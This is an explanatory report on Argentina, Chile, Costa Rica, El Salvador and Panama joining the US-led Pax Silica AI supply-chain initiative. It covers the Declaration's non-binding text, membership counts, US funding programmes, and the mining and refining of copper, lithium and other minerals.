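# Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama in the US-led Pax Silica initiative

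## Pax Silica and the entry of the five countries

Pax Silica is a US-led group of governments that aims to secure the AI supply chain, meaning the minerals, energy, chips, servers, data centres, networks and transport needed to build and run AI systems. The US State Department launched it in Washington on 12 December 2025. Governments join by signing the Pax Silica Declaration. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama signed around the time of the group's second summit, held on 25 and 26 June 2026, and became its first Latin American members. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, or silicon dioxide, the source of the silicon in computer chips, as Alas explained in *Qué es Pax Silica y cómo beneficia a El Salvador con IA* (2026).

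Unlike most of the founding members, the five newcomers do not have large technology industries. The easiest way to see why Washington wanted them is to trace one machine back to the minerals it is made from.

### From the data centre back to the mine

A common type of AI server holds eight accelerators, the processors that do the heavy arithmetic of AI, along with memory chips, network cards, fans and power supplies. It can draw ten kilowatts or more. It sits in a data centre with thousands of others, all of which need uninterrupted electricity, cooling and a fibre connection. Copper carries the current at nearly every point between the substation and the circuit board. In many data centres, lithium-ion batteries supply power for the minutes between a power cut and the start of the generators.

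One step earlier, a manufacturer puts the server together. Taiwanese companies do much of this work, in Taiwan, Mexico and elsewhere. Before the accelerators reach the manufacturer, they go through assembly, testing and packaging, in which a plant cuts the finished silicon into separate chips, encloses them, connects them and checks that they work. The silicon comes from a chip factory, which spends months building billions of transistors in layers on a thin disc. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, even those designed by American companies such as Nvidia. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print circuit patterns with light.

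Chip factories depend on chemical refining, which turns mined ore or brine into material pure enough for industry. Silicon producers start with quartz and remove impurities until only a few atoms in a billion are left. Copper plants turn ore into nearly pure metal, and lithium plants turn brine or rock into compounds for batteries. Gallium, which some power and radio chips need, is mostly a by-product of refining aluminium ore. The mine, quarry or brine field that supplies a refinery is often in another country.

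Latin America's importance here lies in its minerals. In a speech in Paraguay in March, Nigel Clarke, a deputy managing director of the International Monetary Fund, said that Chile, Peru and Mexico account for about 37 percent of the world's copper mining, and that Argentina, Bolivia and Chile hold about half of its lithium resources (Clarke, 2026). The signatories' own shares are smaller, because Peru, Mexico and Bolivia did not sign the Declaration in June. The lithium figure also counts material still in the ground, which may never be used.

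China dominates the middle of the supply chain. It is the world's largest refiner of most of these minerals, and it processes a good deal of ore mined in other countries. A new refinery takes years to plan and build, so a manufacturer that loses its Chinese supplier cannot quickly find another. Beijing used this position in December 2024, when it banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States a day after Washington tightened its limits on chip technology for China. It suspended the ban in November 2025 during a truce in the trade dispute. The trade in these two metals is tiny compared with the trade in AI chips, but a factory that needs gallium cannot substitute another material.

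The State Department calls this kind of exposure "coercive dependencies". Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies central to global AI* reported that reducing them was among the initiative's stated aims at its launch. The intelligence company Stratfor, in *EU, U.S., China* (2026), described an initiative to build "China-free supply chains". The difficulty for the Latin American members is that ore still has to be refined after it is mined. If a Chilean mine sends its copper ore to a Chinese smelter, the Chinese government can still interrupt the supply of copper for servers, whatever Chile has signed. New mines reduce the dependence only if refining capacity outside China grows with them.

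Transport is the other weak point. During the Iran war, ship traffic through the Strait of Hormuz stopped for several weeks. In March 2026, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs and the main architect of Pax Silica, drew a lesson from this about what happens when "the chokepoints, corridors, cables and ports, become the battlefield", as quoted in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. The Panama Canal is a similar chokepoint, which partly explains why Panama mattered to the group even though it has no chip factory.

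### From seven signatories to fourteen

Seven governments signed the Declaration in December 2025: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates also took part in the launch, and Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD attended as guests. The Dutch and the Emiratis signed later, although NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* could be read as saying that they signed that day. Hudson Institute (2026), a Washington think tank that hosted Helberg in January, listed Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as the eighth and ninth signatories.

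India followed in February and the Philippines in April. Asia Society (2026) linked India's entry to its chip designers and its capacity to process critical minerals. The Philippine entry came with a 4,000-acre "Economic Security Zone" on the island of Luzon, which the partners intend as an industrial hub for AI. Finland, Norway and Sweden also joined before the June summit, bringing the total to fourteen.

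In a Financial Times interview summarised by Startmag, Helberg argued for a new body on the grounds that the G7 and the G20 were not suited to managing the AI economy and that there was "no grouping specifically built" for the purpose. In the same week he answered the suspicion that Pax Silica mainly serves American companies by saying that Israel and the United Arab Emirates had built their own technology sectors with American technology. These examples show that a small country can gain from such an arrangement. But it is not obvious that El Salvador or Panama can repeat what they did, because Israel had a strong technology industry and the Emirates had a great deal of capital long before Pax Silica existed.

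### The June summit

At the second summit, held at the US Institute of Peace in Washington, officials met AI companies, investors and executives. *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes a group photograph of representatives of 35 countries and regions.

Helberg opened with the new members. The European Commission, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands had already joined, he told the audience on Thursday 25 June, and Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama would sign that week. He then went through a list of projects, which Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) sets out:

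- a cargo platform called PaxPass, for goods that pass through Panama, with $50 million from the United States;
- an economic security zone in Kazakhstan, to protect mineral supplies;
- the Foundry School, a training programme in advanced manufacturing with Stanford University.

Panama was the only one of the five Latin American countries with its own project on that list. The Stanford curriculum is meant for institutions in all member economies, so the other four may find it useful too.

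On the same day, Helberg announced that 35 countries had signed the separate Joint Statement on AI Opportunity, which favours growth over strict regulation of AI. A country can sign that statement without joining Pax Silica.

He told the Indian news agency IANS that membership was "a two-way street between ourselves as well as all of our members" and that he wanted "tangible projects". In the same interview, carried in Prokerala's *AI security* (2026), he called the group "very flexible". Bean defends the group in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, but reports complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. The complaint about Mexico has some force, since Mexican plants assemble many of the AI servers bound for American data centres.

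### The five signings

The five governments were already close to Washington before June. In March, President Trump invited the presidents or presidents-elect of all five to a regional summit. According to Znojek's *The United States Hosts the “Shield of the Americas” Summit* (2026), the guest list reflected a mixture of ideological affinity, support for Trump's policies and close cooperation with the United States.

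**Costa Rica** joined on Friday 26 June. Foreign Minister Manuel Tovar had led the negotiations and headed the delegation in Washington, which included officials from the ministries of foreign trade and of science and technology. Murillo (2026) collected the ministers' statements. Tovar spoke of investment, economic security, good jobs and training for Costa Rican specialists. Arianna Arce, the acting foreign trade minister, called the country a reliable partner for high-value investment, and the science minister, Paula Bogantes, described joining as recognition of decades of work on skills and technology. The government also presented joining as part of its national semiconductor strategy. On this account, Costa Rica offers a trained workforce and an established technology sector. The ministers did not specify a factory, sum of money or date, and they said more about what they hoped to attract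 than about what the country would offer.

**Panama** had signed by 26 June, when La Estrella de Panamá reported the accession in *Panamá se incorpora a Pax Silica para potenciar la inteligencia artificial* (2026). The newspaper described Pax Silica as a way to strengthen the semiconductor industry and develop technology around AI. According to Jewish Insider's account of his speech, Helberg presented the new cargo project as a help to member countries that ship valuable AI goods through Panama. In that description, Panama is a transit point for other members' goods, and it would need further investment to produce any of them.

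**El Salvador** also joined during the summit. Alas linked its membership to projects already under way there: work with Nvidia's Nemotron family of AI models, the public telemedicine service DoctorSV, and AI tools in state schools. These projects all use AI, which makes El Salvador a customer at the data-centre end of the chain. Its role as a supplier is less clear than that of the other four countries.

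**Argentina** and **Chile** signed on 25 or 26 June. Helberg said on the Thursday that they were about to sign, and the State Department had published its list of ten new signatories by early Friday afternoon in Washington (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026). Of the five countries, these two have the clearest role in the supply chain, as sources of minerals. *Argentina, Chile Join US AI-Minerals Bloc Aimed at China* (Silva, 2026) describes the group as an AI-minerals bloc. Chile already mines very large amounts of copper and lithium. Argentina also produces lithium, but much of its potential, especially in copper, is in deposits that companies have yet to develop.

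### How many members

Reports from the summit give different figures for the size of the group. Jewish Insider gave 22 signatories after the new entries. IANS gave 24, as did the Spanish news agency EFE in *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026), published by ABC Color. The National also gave 24 but named only 21, omitting Chile, El Salvador and Panama. Listing the signatories by date of entry resolves most of the discrepancy.

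| When | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| January to June 2026, before the summit | Finland, India, Norway, Philippines, Qatar, Sweden, United Arab Emirates | 14 |
| Week of the June summit | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama | 24 |
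| By August 2026 | One more | 25 |
| 23 October 2026 | Paraguay | 26 |

So 24 was right at the end of the summit. Helberg's first announcement named nine new members, and El Salvador was the tenth. Omitting El Salvador does not fully explain the figure of 22, because fourteen earlier members and nine new ones make 23. Whoever arrived at 22 must have started from thirteen earlier members. This is guesswork, but they may have left out the United States itself or missed a country that had joined shortly before.

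Two other published figures are easier to explain. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) put the membership at 35, which is the number of countries behind the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity. Bean counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. The table has 23 countries plus the EU at the end of June, so his 24 fits if he was writing after the 25th signature and that signatory was a country. Taiwan was a guest at the launch and is not among the signatories in the table.

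The 25th signature came during the summer. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline from a Washington technology think tank, puts the number of signatories at 25 by August. The 25th may be Italy, since Helberg suggested at the June summit that it would soon join, but this is weak evidence that it signed in July or August.

### Paraguay's accession

Paraguay became the 26th signatory on 23 October 2026. Foreign Minister Rubén Ramírez Lezcano signed at the State Department beside Helberg, according to Telecompaper's *Paraguay joins US scheme to boost AI supply chain*. Paraguay's hydroelectric dams produce far more power than its people use, and data centres need a large, steady supply. The two governments agreed to explore using this power and Paraguay's critical minerals for what the State Department called "super intelligence infrastructure in the Americas". (The Trump administration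 uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general.) Helberg stressed the same two assets when he welcomed Paraguay on 26 October, as Riveros reported in *EE.UU., destaca energía y minerales críticos de Paraguay para “superinteligencia* (2026).

IANS noted in Prokerala's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact* (2026) that the announcement identified no mining project, proposed data centre or American company, and disclosed no investment commitment, construction schedule or financing.

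## What the signatories agreed to and what they can receive

A government that ignored the Pax Silica Declaration would not be breaking international law, because the document is a political declaration rather than a treaty. It is about 500 words long and has no numbered articles. It never uses "shall", the word treaty drafters use for obligations. The signatories "affirm", "recognize", "encourage", "seek" and "intend". The declaration sets no deadline or budget, creates no secretariat or penalty, and omits the usual treaty clauses on ratification, disputes and withdrawal.

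Signatories do not pledge any particular resource in the Declaration, although The Rio Times' *Paraguay Joins US AI Pact as Member No. 26* (2026) presented Paraguay's accession as a pledge of its hydropower and critical minerals to the American AI supply chain. Signatories also remain free to pursue their own industrial policies. The EU, for example, signed shortly after the European Commission had adopted a package on technological sovereignty, including a second Chips Act that aims to strengthen Europe's own chip supply, according to the Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

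### Two versions of the text

Two versions of the Declaration have circulated. NE Global printed one at the launch in December 2025, and the other is in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The Australian version uses milder wording at nearly every point that could offend China.

| Subject | Version printed by NE Global | Version on the Australian government's site |
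|---|---|---|
| Reliance on suppliers | "coercive dependencies" | "excessive dependencies" |
| Excess production | "state-backed overcapacity" | "overcapacity" |
| Sensitive technology and infrastructure | Protection from control "by countries or entities of concern" | Protection from undue control, whoever exercises it |
| Networks and data centres | "only trusted information networks" | "trusted information networks" |
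| Non-market practices | Those "of third countries" | No countries specified |

The Australian version also lacks a paragraph in praise of President Trump's economic diplomacy. Neither version mentions China by name.

The five Latin American governments most likely signed the milder text, which does not contain the phrase "countries of concern". Australia was a founding signatory, so its copy should be reliable. The Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration* is almost identical, except that the signatories intend to work on "enhancing" investment security, not just "cooperating" on it. NE Global may have used an earlier draft, though this is a guess.

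### The commitments

The signatories "encourage efforts to partner" in eight areas: software, advanced AI models, networks, computing and chips, advanced manufacturing, transport logistics, the refining and processing of minerals, and energy. Governments do not have to propose or fund joint projects. NE Global expected joint ventures and co-investment to follow, but these would need separate agreements, and under the Declaration private companies would do most of the investing. The list is open-ended but does not include mining. Dependence on China is greatest in refining, so the choice makes sense, but Argentina and Chile attract the group mainly because of their mineral deposits.

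The passage on sensitive technology and critical infrastructure covers cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies". The word "respective" means that each government continues to apply its own rules on exports, foreign investment and infrastructure. A country that does not screen foreign investment has no duty to start. All signatories intend to cooperate on investment security, and Washington may well press such a country to begin screening, but that pressure would be diplomatic.

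The signatories also "seek to build and deploy" trusted networks, fibre-optic cables and data centres. They did not define "trusted", list approved or banned suppliers, or agree to remove equipment already in use. NE Global's version includes the word "only", so a government that bought one untrusted system would be acting against the Declaration. The Australian version omits the word, which allows a government to build a trusted network next to an untrusted one.

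Market distortion covers overcapacity and dumping. Dumping means selling goods abroad for less than they cost to make or less than they sell for at home. A large supply of cheap refined metal from one country can bankrupt a new refinery in another before it has paid off its loans. The signatories intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate". These could include anti-dumping duties or guaranteed minimum prices. Each government decides what is appropriate and may choose to do nothing.

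The most attractive part of the text for the newcomers is probably the statement that signatories "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology, from energy and chips to models.

Pax Silica membership did not protect countries from losing access to American AI models in June 2026. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce ordered the American company Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government did not clear the models for broad use again until 1 July, so the five countries joined Pax Silica while the block was in force. AthenaLab, a Chilean think tank, pointed out in *Conscious Dependence* that the order made no exception for members. It wanted Chile to propose continuity clauses and advance notice of suspensions for all members, and to negotiate its own guarantees with Washington, including timelines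 and a way to complain.

A State Department representative told The National that American technology dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", and that the coalition is built on that understanding. Washington justified the block on security grounds, and it lasted less than three weeks. Still, AthenaLab is right that members have no assurance of stable access, because a promise to "endeavor" only commits Washington to try and does not even oblige it to warn its partners.

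### The Joint Statement on AI Opportunity

The Joint Statement on AI Opportunity is shorter than the Declaration and no more binding. It is organised around regulation, international cooperation and private industry. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published the full text as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*.

The signers support policies that advance innovation and investment, and they "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment". They plan to cooperate on research into energy, critical minerals, skills and chips, and to explore joint exports of AI technology to partner countries. They also "endeavor to facilitate" cross-border venture capital and intend to help companies invest in data centres. As in the Declaration, there is no deadline, budget, secretariat or penalty.

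A government could sign the statement and still ban some uses of AI, on the grounds that people and companies adopt a technology more readily when they trust it. The passage on rules is headed "Promoting Pro-innovation Regulation", and the signers want to encourage "secure and trusted" AI systems. The text does not contain the word "restriction" and is milder than Helberg's and MLex's descriptions. Helberg told the June summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". MLex went a little further and summarised the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

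Chile signed the statement, according to AthenaLab. Argentina, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama probably did too, since they joined Pax Silica at the same summit.

In May 2024, Chile's previous government sent Congress a bill, partly modelled on the EU's AI Act, that would ban a few uses of AI and regulate high-risk systems. The statement does not legally prevent Chile from passing such a bill. Its effect is more likely to be political, because a minister or company that wants weaker rules can now cite Chile's signature. The same would apply to AI bills in the other four countries if their governments signed.

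### Help with buying American equipment

The practical benefits come from separate US programmes, and the Declaration gives no signatory a right to any of them. One of the first was an AI export "concierge" service, which the State Department announced on 19 February 2026 as a pilot for Pax Silica signatories and their companies (Edwards, 2026, *State Department Launches AI Export ‘Concierge’ Pilot for Pax Silica Partners*).

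The service works through about 270 US diplomatic posts. A ministry or company that wants to build a data centre, for example, can ask for advice and logistical help in buying American hardware, software, power equipment and cooling systems. The department also wants to use the service to promote cryptographic verification, which lets a buyer check that a product is genuine and unaltered.

Such advice could be useful in El Salvador, where the government is already introducing AI in clinics and schools, but it is less relevant to a lithium producer in Argentina. Edwards describes no discount, loan or exemption from US export controls, so a buyer would still need money and, for some advanced chips, a licence. None of the five countries is known to have bought anything through the service.

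On the same day, the department opened a competition for up to $200 million to spread AI-ready smartphones. The programme covers only the Indo-Pacific, so none of the five countries can be recipients.

### The Pax Fund

US foreign assistance goes through several stages before anyone can spend it. Congress appropriates money, usually for a broad account. The State Department allocates part of the account to a particular purpose and notifies Congress. It then obligates the money by signing a grant or contract, and pays it out as the work proceeds.

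The Pax Fund was still early in this process when the department announced it on 26 March 2026. Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund* quotes the official statement that the department "intends, working with Congress, to allocate $250 million". The money is for extracting and processing critical minerals, and for infrastructure and manufacturing, so mining qualifies even though it is not on the Declaration's list.

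The fund is supposed to attract much larger sums from private investors and state-owned investment funds. New Kerala's *US Launches $250M Pax Silica Fund to Secure Global Chip Supply Chains* linked it to the "Trade Not Aid" strategy. Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official for foreign assistance, explained that public money can pay for preparing a site or for some of the construction, so that the private investor has less to finance. He was speaking with Helberg in April, in a discussion transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A New Wave of Foreign Assistance*.

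A grant can raise an investor's return. For example, a mineral-processing plant that costs $100 million and earns $8 million a year returns 8 percent. If a grant covers $20 million of the cost, the investor puts in only $80 million, and the same earnings give a return of 10 percent. That may be enough to make the plant worth building and able to compete with a Chinese company that receives subsidies at home.

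Lewin said the State Department could act faster and take more risk than the US International Development Finance Corporation, the government's main investor in developing countries, because it does not need a conventional financial return. He also called Latin America "the number one area for us". This is encouraging for the five countries, but he was describing a strategic priority and did not promise the region a share of the fund.

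Congress has funded foreign assistance but apparently has not set aside money for the Pax Fund by name. A summary of the fiscal 2026 spending bill by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats describes a new $6.8 billion account that replaces several older programmes for development and economic support. The Pax Fund could draw on an account like this, and $250 million would be less than 4 percent of it.

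The House passed its bill for fiscal 2027 by 217 votes to 209 on 15 July 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *House Passes H.R. 8595* (2026). The bill would cut spending in this area by a further $2.69 billion, but a House vote alone does not make it law. Writing after the June summit, Bean still called for "line-item commitments" from Congress, which suggests that none existed then.

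In August the State Department's Bureau of Economic and Business Affairs (2026) invited applications for the cargo project that starts in Panama, with awards of up to $50 million from the fund. The money would go to the organisations that win the awards, and Panama would benefit mainly from the system they build. None of the five governments is known to have received money from the fund.

### Investors and training

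Helberg also announced a voluntary investor consortium in March, which has much larger ambitions. Kuo, in *Trump administration's 'Pax Silica' fund*, cited a New York Times report that the group could attract up to $1 trillion from allied countries, with the American $250 million as a first step. Reaching $1 trillion would require about $4,000 from other investors for each dollar from the US government. The figure is best read as the most the organisers hope for, since members can still turn down every project.

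Bean named three large investors in connection with the plan: SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the United Arab Emirates. He thought they needed to produce "a few early wins". Kuo did not list any of the five countries, which had not yet joined, as sources of capital. They would probably take part mainly as places to invest. A mining company in Argentina or a chip-packaging plant in Costa Rica could seek money from consortium members, but would have to compete with projects in every other member country and probably outside the group too. No investment by the consortium in any of the five has become public.

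The Foundry School, the manufacturing programme with Stanford, has more modest aims. Jewish Insider reported Helberg as saying that the State Department would sign a memorandum of understanding with the university and that local institutions could "adopt and teach" the curriculum. A technical college in San José or Panama City could therefore offer the course without sending its students to California. Costa Rica looks like an obvious candidate because its ministers stressed training when the country joined.

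Helberg did not say when the curriculum will be ready, who will pay the teachers or whether the colleges will get any equipment. Manufacturing training is expensive when students need to practise on real machines. None of the five is known to have started teaching the course.

### A symbolic agreement or a quick one?

Bean argues that the declaration's loose structure is useful, though critics say a non-binding declaration is only symbolic. He describes Pax Silica as a "hub-and-spoke model", in which the members share a declaration and the United States then makes a separate agreement with each country based on what it does well. Chile and Panama have little in common as suppliers, so a detailed treaty that suited both would be hard to write.

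The loose structure also saves time. The concierge service began ten weeks after the launch of Pax Silica, the department announced the Pax Fund five weeks after that, and the agreement on the Philippine industrial zone followed in April. Lewin recalled that Helberg wanted to start committing the fund's money within a week of announcing it. Binding agreements usually take much longer. Costa Rica, for example, signed a free trade agreement with its neighbours and the United States in 2004, held a referendum on it in 2007 and brought it into force in 2009.

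However, most of these quick results were announcements. The call for applications for the cargo project came more than four months after the Pax Fund was announced. It is also unclear how much the Declaration contributed, since the United States can evidently move fast with willing partners that haven't signed it. Lewin's best example of speed was $400 million for a transport corridor involving Armenia and Azerbaijan, neither of which had joined Pax Silica. The United States and Chile signed a declaration on critical minerals on 12 March, according to DLA Piper's *US and Chile sign joint declaration on critical minerals* (2026), more than three months before Chile became a member.

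Bean himself saw "few tangible outcomes" so far. He suggested that by its first anniversary, in December 2026, the group should have some concrete investments, construction starts or offtake agreements (contracts to buy a mine's or plant's future output). The concierge service, the fund, the consortium and the school are not known to have produced any of these in the five countries, so the critics have the better case for now, at least for these five. The flexibility explains why 19 more signatories could join in less than a year, but it has not yet given the newcomers much they can use.

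Tariffs illustrate what a binding agreement adds. Chile has had a free trade agreement with the United States since 2004. Its schedules set out the duty on each type of product. If Washington charges more, Chile can ask for consultations, then take the dispute to a panel, and eventually withdraw trade benefits of equal value. Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama have comparable agreements, while Argentina has no free trade agreement with the United States.

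The Pax Silica Declaration has no tariff clause, so the United States could raise duties on a member's goods without violating it. When Helberg defended Pax Silica before a House committee on 24 February 2026, Legis1's *State Department's Helberg Pitches "Pax Silica" to House Foreign Affairs Panel* described an administration that was courting allies as economic partners while alienating them with tariffs.

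Even a binding agreement does not fully protect a country. In April 2025 the Trump administration imposed a 10 percent tariff on most goods from Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama, despite their trade agreements with the United States. Those agreements at least gave the four governments legal grounds to complain, although a small country that sells much of its output to the United States may hesitate to do so.

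## Which minerals AI hardware needs and where supply is concentrated

Argentina and Chile produce only some of the minerals that AI hardware needs. A large data centre contains thousands of tonnes of copper but very little gallium or germanium. Yet those two metals would be much harder to replace than copper if a supplier stopped selling them.

### What each mineral does

Copper carries current to the servers and forms the tiny wires inside most chips and the plates that draw heat away from liquid-cooled processors. Aluminium can replace copper in power cable and some electrical equipment, according to *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), an annual mineral summary from the US Geological Survey (USGS).

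Data centres use lithium in their backup batteries, though those with enough floor space can use lead-acid batteries instead. Jaskula (2026), in *Lithium*, estimated that batteries of all kinds use 88 percent of the world's lithium supply. Most of those batteries are in electric cars.

Steelmakers add molybdenum to help steel withstand heat and corrosion, for example in power plants. Some memory chip makers have begun to use it for very fine wiring. Silver conducts electricity better than any other metal, so it is useful in switch contacts and solder. In *Silver*, Hartingh (2026) put electrical and electronic goods at 25 percent of American silver use. A server needs little of either metal, and several countries mine them.

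Gallium nitride chips switch current quickly and waste little energy as heat, so power supplies can be smaller. Gallium arsenide is used in some of the lasers that send data between servers. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, found that gallium chips have no effective substitute in many defence uses. Germanium's main role is in fibre-optic cables, where a small amount in the glass core helps keep light from leaking out. Fibre optics was the largest American use of germanium in 2025, according to Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*.

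The rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Neodymium and praseodymium make small, strong magnets for cooling fans and hard drives, and dysprosium and terbium help these magnets work at high temperatures. Erbium amplifies light signals in long cables. The United States relies on imports for all its compounds and metals of the heavier rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and erbium, according to Johnston (2026) in *Rare Earths (Heavy)*.

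Mines produced about 23 million tonnes of copper in 2025, while world output of new gallium was about 900 tonnes.

### Who mines and who refines

The table below shows shares of world output in 2025. The mining shares for copper, lithium, molybdenum and silver are calculated from tonnages published by Flanagan, Jaskula, Polyak (*Molybdenum*, 2026) and Hartingh. The lithium total excludes US production, which is confidential. The rare-earth figures and the refining shares for copper and lithium are International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates, which BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute, summarised in *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026).

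| Mineral | Largest mining countries | China's share of mining | China's share of refining | Chile and Argentina's share of mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Chile 23%, DR Congo 14%, Peru 12% | 8% | 47% | Chile 23% |
| Lithium | Australia 32%, China 21%, Chile 19% | 21% | 74% | Chile 19%, Argentina 8% |
| Molybdenum | China 37%, Chile 16%, United States 15% | 37% | No USGS figure | Chile 16% |
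| Silver | Mexico 24%, Peru 14%, China 13% | 13% | No USGS figure | Chile 5%, Argentina 3% |
| Gallium | By-product of aluminium and zinc | Not applicable | 99% of new metal | None |
| Germanium | By-product, mainly of zinc and coal | Not applicable | Largest producer, share uncertain | None |
| Rare earths | China 59% | 59% | 84% (magnet metals) | None |

The gap between China's share of mining and its share of refining is widest in lithium and copper, the two minerals for which Argentina and Chile matter most. China mines a fifth of the world's lithium and refines three quarters of it. It mines less than a tenth of the world's copper and refines almost half.

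Refining is mostly becoming more concentrated. Excluding rare earths, the average share of the top refining country rose from 70 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025, according to the IEA. In rare earths, the top refiner's share fell from more than 90 percent to 85 percent over the same period, after new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia (IEA, *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment*, 2026). So governments can reduce their dependence on the top refiner, although slowly.

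### From brine to lithium carbonate

The salt flats of the Andes lie above brine, very salty water that contains dissolved lithium. In the older extraction method, operators pump the brine into a series of shallow ponds, where the sun and wind evaporate the water. Ordinary salt crystallises first, followed by potassium and magnesium salts, as the remaining liquid moves from pond to pond. After a year or more, the lithium concentration can rise from 0.1 or 0.2 percent to about 6 percent.

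A chemical plant then removes leftover boron, magnesium and calcium, heats the liquid and adds soda ash, or sodium carbonate. Lithium carbonate barely dissolves in hot water, so it settles out as a white powder:

2 LiCl + Na₂CO₃ → Li₂CO₃ + 2 NaCl

The plant filters, washes and dries the powder, which battery companies can use directly if it is pure enough. The ponds need little fuel, but they are slow and leave much of the lithium in the discarded salts.

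Direct extraction replaces most or all of the pond stage. The operator pumps brine through a tank of beads that capture lithium and let most other salts pass. Water or weak acid then washes the lithium off the beads. Membranes and evaporators concentrate the dilute solution, and the last step is the same reaction with soda ash. The separation takes hours instead of months and usually recovers more of the lithium. The operator can also pump the used brine back underground. But the process needs more electricity and often a lot of fresh water, and beads that work at one salt flat may work badly at another.

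Australia ships most of its lithium as concentrated rock that still needs chemical treatment, but a brine producer usually exports a refined chemical. This is why the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) left lithium out when it calculated that Latin America refines only about 20 percent of the key energy minerals it mines.

Before lithium carbonate can be used in a battery, one factory has to turn it into cathode material, the powder that forms the positive electrode, and another has to build the cells. Outside China, planned cathode capacity is only about a third of projected lithium mining capacity, according to the IEA.

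Chile and Argentina supplied 97 percent of US lithium imports between 2021 and 2024, according to Jaskula. That share does not by itself show that the United States has a secure supply from friendly countries, because it imported only about 3,800 tonnes in 2025, less than 5 percent of what the two countries mined. One likely reason is that many of the batteries Americans use are imported as finished cells, so the lithium goes through factories in Asia first.

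### From copper ore to cathode

Most copper goes through five stages:

1. The mine crushes and grinds ore that usually contains less than 1 percent copper.
2. A plant next to the mine mixes the powder with water and chemicals and blows air through it. The copper minerals stick to the bubbles and float. The dried froth, called concentrate, is 25 to 30 percent copper, and most of the rest is iron and sulphur.
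3. A smelter melts the concentrate and blows in oxygen. The sulphur leaves as gas, which the smelter turns into sulphuric acid, and the iron ends up in a waste layer called slag. The metal is then about 99 percent copper.
4. A refinery hangs plates of this metal in a bath of acid and runs a current through it. Copper dissolves from the plates and collects on thin sheets as cathode, which is 99.99 percent pure. Silver and gold sink to the bottom.
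5. A mill turns the cathode into rod and wire.

A country that exports concentrate carries out only the first two stages. Flanagan estimates that Chile mined 5.3 million tonnes of copper in 2025 and refined 1.7 million. That leaves about 3.6 million tonnes, or 68 percent, for other countries to refine.

Miners can turn some ores directly into copper cathode at the mine. They trickle acid through a heap of ore, extract the dissolved copper with a solvent and use an electric current to form the cathode. Chile produces roughly 1.2 million tonnes a year this way, according to the mining news site Mining.com's *Acid test* (2026), so this route probably accounts for most of its refined copper output.

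This shortcut avoids Chinese smelters but needs a lot of sulphuric acid. China banned acid exports from May to the end of 2026, after the war in the Middle East had disrupted sulphur supplies. The ban cut off almost a quarter of the acid the rest of the world needs, and some copper producers reportedly had only 30 to 60 days of acid or sulphur in stock. Even the copper that Chile doesn't export as concentrate therefore depends partly on China's export policy.

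### The copper in a one-gigawatt data centre

A one-gigawatt data centre, a very large one by the standards of 2026, would need less than 1 percent of the copper that Chile mines in a year. Estimates of the exact amount vary a lot. Tom's Hardware cited a study of a Microsoft site built in Chicago in 2009, which arrived at 27 tonnes per megawatt. For one gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, that makes 27,000 tonnes:

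27,000 ÷ 5,300,000 = 0.5 percent of Chile's annual mine output

Chilean mines produce that much in about two days. AI data centers may need more copper than older ones because they use more power and liquid cooling. An expert quoted by Industrial Info Resources estimated that one gigawatt of capacity could require up to 50,000 tons, which is 0.9 percent of Chile's annual mine output, or three and a half days of production. The two estimates equal 1.6 and 2.9 percent of the copper Chile refines annually.

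These figures exclude on-site power plants. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, estimated that on-site power roughly doubles the metal a data centre needs. Doubling the higher estimate would bring the total to just under 2 percent of Chile's mine output.

The world's data centres use around half a million tonnes of copper a year, according to BHP's *Why AI tools and data centres are driving copper demand* (2025). That equals about 9 percent of Chile's output, but less than 2 percent of the world's copper consumption. BHP, which mines copper and so has an interest in high forecasts, expects the amount to grow six-fold by 2050, to about 3 million tonnes. Industrial Info Resources expected data centres to account for only about 1 percent of demand in 2030, and a study by S&P Global found that AI was an important but not dominant source of growth, as Axios' *Copper's emerging global needs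 include AI, defense and robots* (2026) reported.

### Where the shortages are

The IEA projects that existing and planned mines will fall about 25 percent short of copper demand in 2035, and it expects a lithium deficit too. New mines in Argentina and Chile would help narrow both gaps.

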